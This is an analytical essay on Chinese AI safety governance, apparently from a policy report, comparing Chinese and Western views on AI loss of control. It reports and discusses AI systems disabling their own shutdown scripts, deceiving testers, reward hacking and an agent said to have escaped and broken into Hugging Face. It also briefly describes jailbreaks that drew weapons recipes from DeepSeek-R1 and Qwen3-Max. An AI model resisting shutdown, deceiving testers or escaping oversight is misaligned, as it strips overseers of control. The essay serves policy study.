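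TC260 made a proposal in 2024 that would have suited such a model better: AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity should register with the authorities and have safeguards throughout their life cycle, including research and testing. This threshold would apply however few people used the system.

The appendix on agents is the longest of the three in the new version, at nine of the Chinese text's 48 numbered pages. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who explained the framework on television, traced the new emphasis to late 2025, when large models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In the section on agents, TC260 lists excessive permissions, misread intentions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory. Some of these, such as hijacked goals, are ordinary security problems in which an attacker takes control, rather than cases of AI escaping human control.

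### What companies have to do

The three frameworks are guidance rather than law. Wen thinks companies still have reasons to comply, since customers may trust those that do and regulators can judge companies by the framework. Chinese companies depend heavily on regulators' goodwill, so this pressure could be strong, but officials remain free to decide how strict to be.

China's binding AI rules mostly address issues other than loss of control. Xinhua lists an amended Cybersecurity Law, which brings AI into cybersecurity legislation, and regulations on deepfakes and generative AI, but presents none of them as a rule against loss of control. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer wrote that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for the binding rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs had been secondary concerns.

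| Text | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Law | AI as part of cybersecurity |
| Regulations on deepfakes and generative AI | Binding on the services they cover | Mainly content, with some protection of privacy and against discrimination |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines from the CAC and other authorities | Improper behaviour by agents, including "operational loss of control" |
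| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Deception, refusal to shut down, escape from human control and many other risks |
| Company pledge, December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing and research on frontier AI |

The guidelines on agents are the closest regulators have come to a rule on loss of control. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision over what agents do. These provisions are more specific than anything in Xi's speech, but an obligation to "improve" is hard to enforce without a minimum standard.

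Suppose a Chinese company finds before release that its new agent disabled its own shutdown script in two of 100 tests. The framework describes this behaviour, and under the guidelines the company should get better at preventing it. But as far as their published descriptions show, neither text sets a limit that two failures in 100 would exceed. Regulators would have much firmer grounds to act under the rules on generative AI if the released agent wrote banned political content for the public.

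This could change fairly quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for 24 current and future standards four months after the first framework, and some, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. The plan also included standards on loss of control, among them a planned guide to building safety guardrails, though Concordia AI could not tell in early 2025 whether anyone was working on the guide. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

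A general AI law, which could turn some of the framework's advice into duties with penalties, is further off. In March 2025 China's legislature promised only to strengthen research on legislation. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up this research.

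## Whether official warnings reflect conviction

Chinese officials can call for human control of AI without believing that anyone might lose it. Evidence of conviction therefore has to come from statements and actions that only a worried government would be likely to choose, such as sacrifices made to prevent a loss of control. A government that merely finds such calls useful would probably give up little for them.

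A statement is stronger evidence of conviction if it commits the speaker to a sacrifice that few people would accept unless they meant it. A minister who says that AI must remain under human control gives up nothing, so she could say it just as easily without believing it. If she orders China's best laboratory to hold back a model for three months because it deceived its testers, she loses time in the AI race and angers a powerful company.

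Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader sincerely fears losing control of AI. A fearful leader would have a 90% chance of calling for human control, and an unworried one an 80% chance, because the phrase is popular. The call should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. Now suppose a fearful leader would have a 30% chance of taking an action that requires sacrifice, such as holding back a major model, and an unworried one a 3% chance. Taking that action would be much stronger evidence than not taking it. Starting again from 50%, the observer's estimate should rise to 91% if the leader holds back the model, but fall only to 42% if the leader doesn't, because most fearful leaders wouldn't have done so either.

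### Three readings

Chinese leaders may issue warnings out of conviction, because they believe AI might escape human control and want to prevent it. They may also do it for standing, because the warnings make China look responsible, give it influence over global rules and help its companies sell AI abroad. A third possible motive is information control, with talk of "control" serving mainly to justify the party's power over what models write and what companies do. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main motive.

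| Evidence | Conviction | Standing | Information control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic speeches | Detailed warnings about rogue systems, even where no foreigner is listening | Warnings mostly for foreigners, and talk of growth at home | "Control" at home mostly refers to content |
| Spending | Research and tests on deception and resistance to shutdown | Bodies that host foreigners and publish in English | Filters, registries and content checks |
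| Binding rules | Developers must test for dangerous behaviour before release | Pledges and voluntary frameworks | Strict duties on content |
| Restraint on companies | The state stops models that fail such tests | Nothing that slows Chinese companies | Penalties for political output |

Leaders can have all three motives at once, and different officials can have different ones. The tests are useful mainly for finding out which motives are strong enough to affect policy.

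### Warnings at home

Leaders have raised the danger in settings with little diplomatic value, such as Politburo study sessions and the national emergency plan. Government agencies have also warned the public about particular products. In early 2026, as people across China were installing the agent OpenClaw, the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged security risks in some versions. The national cybersecurity emergency team then warned of hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins and agents that misread what users want. The Ministry of State Security later published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" ("lobster farming" is a popular nickname for using OpenClaw). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social platform RedNote.

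These warnings worked slightly against the government's goal of getting people to adopt AI quickly, and they are hard to explain as diplomacy. But they were mostly about hackers, leaks and misinformation, so they are better evidence that officials worry about insecure agents than that they fear losing control of AI.

Some domestic texts openly give other motives. An expert commentary on TC260's second framework, quoted by China Media Project, said the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand globally. In the preface to its January 2026 report for industry, CAICT argued that AI needs a "safety core" for the industry to grow sustainably. These arguments would persuade even an official who didn't fear rogue AI, though an official who wants exports and growth may fear it too.

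Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, he summarised their answer as "we don't know what we think about it". The subject was on their agenda, but they had no settled view. All three readings depend on officials knowing what they want, and in September 2025 some apparently did not.

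Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who worked on China, described a more diplomatic motive in the same conversation. Beijing was unreceptive at first when the Biden administration proposed talks on AI safety. Gewirtz said Chinese officials changed their minds partly because they saw that the world expected leadership from the two powers and that agreeing had little downside. If Beijing had already been frightened of AI, it would probably have needed less persuading, although it was also angry about American export controls at the time.

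### New tests and new committees

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, a set of tests for AI models and the products built on them. CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025, but the new version adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. It also adds a frontier safety category, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

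Adding a category to a benchmark is better evidence of conviction than a speech, because someone has to design the tests and people can later ask for the results. But it still takes fairly little effort. Running the tests takes more, and stopping a company from releasing a model that fails takes far more. In the spring Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and it was unclear when the rest would follow. The first results of the year were for agents on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

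Companies also seem free not to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. It has previously published results without naming the models. If a company's engineers found that its model deceived testers in 5% of trials, the company could stay away or enter only the tests it expected to pass. A certificate would help its sales, while a bad result would probably do it little harm if CAICT didn't name the model.

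Appointments to official committees are similarly ambiguous evidence. On 20 March TC260 created a working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose "45-degree law" is that safety should keep pace with capability. At the group's first meeting, Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks. His deputies come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. Choosing Zhou would fit a concern among leaders about rogue AI, but including the police institute would also fit a concern about information control.

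The group's published priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails, data protection and risk grading, but do not mention loss of control by name. A later TC260 report on agents mostly addresses problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets as a sign of some concern about human control. TC260 wants six new standards on agents within one to two years. If they include a minimum standard for shutdown, that would be much stronger evidence of this concern than the report.

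Researchers have gone further than the committees. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which follows Zhou's 45-degree law, proposes ways to protect frontier models against both attackers and "out-of-control risks". *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), published the same month, provides another framework for evaluating frontier risks. One of its 21 authors is Zeng Yi, who has argued for years that superintelligence could endanger humanity. This work takes skilled people's time and is hard to explain as information control, but it is better evidence of the scientists' convictions than of the leaders'.

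Spending would be a better test of conviction, but figures are scarce. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), Zhou said in July 2024 that only 1% of investment was going to AI security or safety. The new institutions may have raised that share since, although a committee costs very little compared with the computing power for a frontier model.

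### What the laboratories do

Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 and found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. In a report with colleagues, he writes that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". The people he met in the laboratories followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. They also thought of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which suggests a useful worker more than a system that might resist its makers.

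Sixth Tone, a state-backed English-language news site, also found that many Chinese companies at the conference cared more about making AI cheaper to run than about building the most powerful model. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the site he had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

Chinese regulation may itself reduce testing for frontier risks. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for these risks was "nowhere near" the American level, partly because they had so many other obligations to the state. American companies faced few rules, which left them more energy for voluntary tests. If a hypothetical Chinese laboratory has ten people working on safety and eight of them prepare the content assessment that the law requires, only two remain to check whether the model deceives its testers. The state would then be prioritizing information control over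 rogue AI in practice, even if no leader ever decided that it mattered more.

Laboratory staff told Graylin that American limits on chips also make companies skimp on safety, because tests need computing power. This is plausible, but the companies want the limits lifted, so their staff have good reason to say it.

AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, which covers work to prevent loss of control, and Google DeepMind got a D. The other six companies got an F, including DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as Meta and xAI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause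 unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous threshold.

The grades depend largely on what companies publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some companies may therefore do more than their grades suggest. Poor practice also does not prove that warnings are insincere, because competition can make companies neglect a danger that their own staff believe in. Anthropic's practice falls short too, yet one of its researchers gave up shares to speak about the fear of losing control of AI.

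Chinese AI companies may also have changed their practices since the conference. Concordia AI's briefs from September and October report a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and efforts by DeepSeek to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or scoring well without doing the task properly. A staged release is a modest sacrifice, since it delays income and lets competitors catch up. But companies also release models in stages to prevent misuse, so this one doesn't necessarily reflect fear of losing control.

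### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform lets people compare models instead of statements. It applies existing tests for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks to models from 15 leading developers worldwide. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index that indicates how dangerous it may be.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. One test measures honesty, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on it, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50.

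A risk index can rise as models become more capable, even if their safety does not get worse. For simplicity, suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points a model lacks. A model that scores 40 for capability and 60 out of 100 for safety has an index of 16. If its successor scores 60 for capability and the same for safety, the index is 24, or 50% higher.

In its platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In the update of 12 August, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had passed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

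The stagnation was a finding about frontier models in general. It doesn't show that Chinese developers in particular were neglecting loss of control, so it doesn't count against the view that official warnings reflect conviction. In the 2025 report, Grok, from the American company xAI, was the model family whose loss-of-control risk rose sharply, while the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models became less risky after early peaks, but only for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. The simplest explanation is that customers and governments everywhere demand protection against misuse and rarely ask whether a model would resist being shut down.

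### The case that control means political control

Two critiques from outside China support the other readings. In the first, Alex Colville of China Media Project tested the claim that heavily regulated Chinese models are safe. In late 2025, Colville used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give detailed recipes. This took about five minutes, whereas British government testers had needed up to seven hours to defeat the safeguards of some models.

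Colville asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI would fail at something as basic as blocking weapons recipes. One answer is that regulators check political content much more carefully, as the information-control reading predicts. But weapons recipes are a misuse problem, and a government might do little about misuse while still fearing rogue AI. Colville's examples also suggest that Beijing's orders are not always carried out. Local officials routinely ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, when Beijing also wanted growth. A company's bad safeguards are therefore weak evidence of what Xi believes.

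Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more categorical. In *Red Lines* (2026), he calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control" that is not about safety in the Western sense. The binding rules support this view well. They require AI systems to reflect socialist values, make developers pass a broad security assessment before offering a model to the public, and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

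Remler's evidence is weaker on loss of control. Remler highlights the risks to "existing social order" and to supply chains in the 2025 framework, but doesn't mention the framework's new principle of preventing loss of control. Remler also largely sets aside uncontrolled behaviour by AI, because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. The report came out in June 2026, before Xi's speech in Shanghai and the third framework. It makes a strong case that political control is the main purpose of the binding rules, but not that officials are indifferent to rogue AI.

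Remler's account of the party suggests a reason for it to fear losing control of AI, since a party that tolerates no independent centres of power should be alarmed by a machine that might become one. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that the party under Xi plans for catastrophic worst cases more than any other regime he could think of. The two readings may therefore have the same source, because leaders who want to control everything want to control AI too. The same tools could also serve both aims. An official with access to a model's parameters could look for political bias or for signs of deception.

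### Two observers at one conference

Paul Triolo, also of the Center for China Analysis, attended the same conference as Graylin. His account, which Graylin and colleagues print beside Graylin's own, describes a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking on AI safety. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks China has largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

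As in their accounts of the word *anquan*, Triolo was mostly describing research institutions, while Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators. Graylin accepted that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Triolo was also describing a change since 2025, while Graylin was describing the situation at the time. Triolo's report of a major shift and Graylin's report of little concern could both be right if, for example, the number of specialists working on loss of control had grown from 50 to 200 in a year while 20,000 developers ignored the subject.

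Triolo explains why the shift might not affect the companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to evaluate frontier models, but he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. Its specialists can therefore be sincere and still may have no power to stop a release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

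The accounts of the regulators are harder to reconcile. Graylin wrote that they remained focused on content, not loss of control. Two months later, TC260 published its third framework under the CAC's guidance, with detailed passages on models that deceive testers and refuse to shut down. Either the regulators' thinking changed quickly, or Graylin's contacts did not know what the drafters were working on. The rules that companies have to obey, however, still focus on content, as Graylin wrote.

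### Restraint

No explanation fits all the evidence, but the best one is that some officials and many of their advisers take the danger seriously, while the leadership has not yet given it priority over growth or political control. A desire for international standing or control of information is not enough to easily explain the warnings to domestic audiences and the technical research on deception by AI. However, the strictest rules concern content, and tests for loss of control seem to be voluntary.

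Chinese leaders may mean their warnings about AI even though they refuse to slow it down. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, and that neither government agreed to slow AI development when Xi visited Washington in September. But Amodei's proposal came with tighter chip controls on China, which even a Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI would have rejected. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone who believes this can fear losing control and still prefer better safeguards to slower development.

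China's new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI analysed in October, are harder to interpret. Chinese companies can lose customers when foreign access to a model is limited, so such limits are a real sacrifice. While they were still under discussion, a contributor to the DigiChina forum found it unclear whether they reflected worry about misaligned AI or about technology leaking abroad. The scope of the controls should help to show which. A model that might escape human control is as dangerous in China as it is abroad, so a government worried about that would also restrict its use at home.

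China could restrain its AI companies suddenly, as it did its internet companies. Gewirtz said the state at first left internet companies largely alone as long as they censored what they were told to, but cracked down on the whole sector once it saw wider risks. Gewirtz expects something similar for AI. The clearest sign that officials believe their own warnings would be a regulator blocking the release of a Chinese model that obeyed every content rule but had disabled its own shutdown script in testing.

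## How Chinese and Western framings differ

If a Chinese regulator blocked a model because it had disabled its own shutdown script, many American researchers would share the regulator's fear. They might still disagree with the regulator about what AGI would be, whether China and the United States are racing to build it, and who should have the power to stop it.

### A baseline from 2024

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, by Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin, compares public statements by leading figures in China and the United States. They searched in Chinese for the usual term for AGI (通用人工智能), then for related terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to Chinese officials and to scientists at institutions that advise the government. For the United States, they concentrated on politicians and on testimony to Congress.

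Chinese and Western experts both feared AGI, an intelligence explosion and AI systems that escape human control. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity scientist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI willing to hurt people in defence of its "right to survive" could end up fighting them. Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern about self-preservation in 2023, when he told the US Senate that loss of control could come within a few years if an AI's goal implied keeping itself running. The clearest difference was that the Chinese texts also covered banned content. Under one standard, companies were to suspend users who entered "unhealthy" or illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day.

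The study can't show how common these fears were, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say they were not trying to describe the debate about whether those risks are plausible. This kind of search could have found a page of quotations from each country even if half of American AI professors and only one in 200 Chinese ones had warned of an intelligence explosion.

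The two groups of speakers are also hard to compare. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, four are from scientists and three are from a single TC260 standard. Of the five American quotations, three are from members of Congress and one is from Bengio, who works in Montreal.

Since then, politicians' positions have changed more than scientists' have. In the 2024 sample, the Chinese warnings about AI turning on people came from scientists, but Xi now speaks of loss of control himself. The American government has moved in a different direction. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute wanted to "lead an inclusive, international network" on the science of AI safety, whereas the Trump administration opposes global rules for AI. The administration still treats AI safety as a matter of national security in an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June 2026, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing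 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, sees the two governments converging on the importance of safety while trusting each other less.

### What AGI is

Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", with no notion of a conscious or godlike machine. Graylin and colleagues suggest that this may cause misunderstandings with parts of the American debate. But OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of work, as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

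The bigger difference is in what people expect AGI to do next. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the host had heard that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had another test for AGI, which was whether AI researchers used more of the company's computing power than human researchers did. If a model could do the work of accountants, lawyers and call-centre staff but could not design a better model, it would count as AGI for the Chinese laboratories and fail Altman's test. His test is closer to the fear of losing control, because an AI that does most of the research might begin to improve itself.

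Chinese officials often mean something even more modest by AGI. According to an essay from the newsletter High Capacity, copied on the site Personal Learnings, they use 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, almost interchangeably with "AI". Tse notes that the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, its blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. An official who promises to support 通用人工智能 may therefore be promising more data centres and better software.

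Company founders in China are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI," using the English abbreviation. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes a circulated transcript of an investor meeting in which he ranked AGI research above revenue. At Fudan, Yang, Chen and colleagues go further and describe a superintelligence that has first-person experience, is self-aware and knows how to preserve itself. This is close to a conscious machine, which the laboratories' definition leaves out.

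### Who loses control

Xi wants AI to stay "always under human control", and American company leaders also speak for humanity as a whole. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would choose to go without superintelligence altogether if creating it "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

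Other people in both countries worry about what a loss of control would do to states. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises warnings from Chinese experts in May 2026 that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social security problems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) fears that open models will spread dangerous abilities "beyond Beijing's ability to control". The Chinese state would then lose control of a technology even if every copy of the model obeyed its user.

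A person can also lose control of their own judgement. Yang, Chen and colleagues discuss an American man who, in their account, became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father has sued Google. Yang and colleagues argue that the usual way to manage risk, which is to identify a danger, estimate its probability and then reduce it, fails here because the AI gradually changed the person who was supposed to judge the danger. Google could have switched the chatbot off at any time, so this was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

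This concern with relationships also draws on Western thought. The Fudan team takes its main idea from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people become who they are inside shared spaces, such as a family or a nation. The team argues that a person and a chatbot form a new space of this kind.

### How soon

Tse said in 2025 that Chinese companies and policymakers talk much less than Western ones about when AGI will arrive. In an example of Western urgency, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human intervention and that this was "a time that calls for extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

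Some Chinese forecasts, however, give timelines that are just as short. A dialogue summary on Fudan University's website predicts that AI able to complete 90% of human tasks will emerge within two to three years. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reports that Chen Deli of DeepSeek was more cautious in November 2025 and thought AI could take over most human work in ten to twenty years.

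Most of the Fudan summary is about business opportunities, and it also advises young people not to fear AI. People who imagine AGI as a very good worker can expect it soon and worry mainly about jobs. Pachocki's forecast is more alarming because he predicts that AI will improve itself.

Western experts disagree about dates too. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who took their first degree in the United States expected machines to overtake humans decades later than those who took theirs in China. There is therefore no good evidence that Chinese scientists as a group think AGI is further away than Western scientists do.

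Chinese companies may have more pressing problems. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* lists what people in the industry mostly think about, including American chip restrictions, registering models with the state, content rules and copyright. People who have to deal with all of these before the next release may think little about self-improving AI, regardless of when they expect it.

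### Development against safety

Vice-Premier Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, expressing the usual official view in China that safety makes fast development possible. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, describes a similar approach in Graylin and colleagues' report. The State Council has told regulators to spot new risks and ban specific things quickly, but to avoid deterring innovation by people acting in good faith.

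OpenAI's experience in September 2026 fits the brakes comparison less well. Altman and Brockman said that pausing work on the company's most capable models after an agent escaped came "at a real competitive cost". A laboratory that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, which is why the two want every laboratory to accept the same limits.

Zeng Yi also thinks the two aims can conflict. He argued in China Daily that companies should not lower guardrails out of fear of limiting a model's abilities, which assumes that guardrails may limit them. Chinese developers who told Graylin that the existing rules were a burden evidently saw a conflict too, contrary to the official comparison.

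Conversely, some Americans believe that faster development can make people safer. OpenAI's *AI policy window* repeats Brockman's idea of a limited period in which the best models can help defenders. If a company could use its new model to repair hospital software before attackers obtain a similar one, delaying the model could leave the hospital vulnerable. The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because a model that might deceive its developers would be a poor choice for defense.

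### Whether there is a race to win

Many people in Washington see AI as "a contest between nations over global power and influence", Chan writes in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that China's real race "isn't about beating the US to AGI supremacy" but about integrating AI into the economy over years and decades.

How much a company or country will sacrifice for safety depends partly on how it expects to benefit from AI. Suppose a laboratory finds a problem that will take three months to fix. If the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, the delay could give that advantage to a rival. If the benefits come from 20 years of putting AI into factories and hospitals, three months is only about 1% of that time.

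Tse's organisation promotes international cooperation, which gives him a reason to play down rivalry. Some of the evidence for his view is also weak. The podcast's host points out that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even after the Trump administration allowed their sale, which would be odd in an all-out race, but the government may have declined in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. In 2026 Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips and trained their best models largely on foreign hardware.

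China is competing for customers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Unlike a race to AGI, this competition has no endpoint, but a company can still cut corners on safety to win users.

Some Americans also reject the idea of a race with a single winner. Loke thinks the United States is losing influence abroad because it cares too much about keeping the most advanced models, while China offers cheap models that anyone can adapt. Meanwhile, Liang's decision to put AGI ahead of revenue suggests that at least one leading Chinese laboratory cares about more than the economy.

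### Open weights

The sharpest disagreement is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's best public model on a coding leaderboard. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the next day Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

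CNAS takes the opposite view of such releases. Nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so a government that sets rules for release will sometimes misjudge a model. People anywhere could then adapt it to carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens.

This is an argument about misuse, but open weights also make loss of control harder to reverse. If a company discovers that its closed model resists shutdown, it can withdraw the model from every user at once. If people have made 10,000 copies of an open model and delete 99% of them when the company asks, 100 remain. But independent researchers can examine an open model closely and may find the problem before the company does.

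The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for openness. When Hugging Face needed help defending itself against OpenAI's escaped agent, a closed American model refused its requests, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Loke and Xiao both cite the episode as a reason for China and the United States to cooperate. It also shows that a safeguard against misuse can hinder someone trying to regain control of an AI system.

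Beijing has commercial and diplomatic reasons to favour open release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that sharing good models puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve opinion of China. The article infers that officials did not consider the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk. They may still have seen a risk and decided the benefits were greater.

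Neither country has a single position. In early July, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts rules that vary with a model's risk. Opinions can also differ within a company. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot told a visitor that their research team preferred open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

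KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models and that American technology companies object. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server. That is a good answer to an American company that fears its data will end up in China, but it doesn't help with a model that might deceive its user, which would be just as dangerous on an American server.

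### Which remedy

Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

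Like Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", the proposal ties progress in capability to progress in safety. Perplexity would serve as a unit for Zhou's capability axis, but neither he nor OpenAI has a unit for safety.

Official Chinese remedies, such as the laws and monitoring Xi called for, give governments a larger role. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which MIRI quotes, supports discussions at the United Nations to "establish an international institution to govern AI". Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts also ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework for AI, keeps presenting itself as the leader on safety.

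OpenAI is closer to the Chinese government than to its own on the need for shared AI rules. The Chinese government wants international rules but has dismissed an American proposal to slow down. The Trump administration rejects both a slowdown and global rules. OpenAI's leaders want shared limits that could bring development to a halt, and Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for common standards.

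Both China and the West have dissenters. Zeng has supported a pause since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories made a smaller request, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Yang, Chen and colleagues propose a more unusual remedy, an ethical contract between humans and AI. Software would monitor conflicts between the two and suspend any disputed matter until people had discussed and decided it. The plan leaves the final decision to humans, but it depends on the AI revealing the conflict and respecting the suspension, and a system that could deceive its testers might do neither.

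### Wording, priority and substance

The table sorts the seven questions by whether the two sides differ mainly in wording, priority or substance, and suggests what might narrow each difference. A difference in wording disappears once both sides define their terms. When the difference is one of priority, both sides accept the same dangers but would spend their time and money on different ones. A difference of substance remains after terms are defined, because the two sides believe incompatible things or want incompatible outcomes.

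| Question | Main difference | What might narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | Wording | Naming an ability, such as doing AI research unaided |
| Who loses control | Wording | Saying who can no longer stop which system |
| How soon | Priority | Evidence that AI can improve itself without engineers |
| Development against safety | Priority | A Chinese model that fails a serious test just before release |
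| Whether there is a race to win | Substance | Evidence of whether a lead of a few months lasts |
| Open weights | Substance | Safeguards that still work after users modify a model |
| Which remedy | Substance | Agreement on who may order a halt |

It is sometimes hard to judge whether Chinese and American framings differ in wording or in substance. The difference over who loses control is mostly one of wording, because speakers in both countries worry about humanity, states and individuals losing control, often without saying which they mean. But the difference is substantive if a Chinese official thinks the Communist Party must be the one in control, because an American researcher could accept the official's definition of every word and still object.

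The dispute over open weights could also become one about priority. If both governments came to believe that a particular model might copy itself and resist being shut down, Beijing would have a strong reason to keep it closed. The remaining disagreement would be about less dangerous models, where China has more to gain from openness. China's export controls of October 2026 have not gone that far, and Concordia AI summed them up as "not the end of open weight".

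## What agreement and disagreement mean for international cooperation

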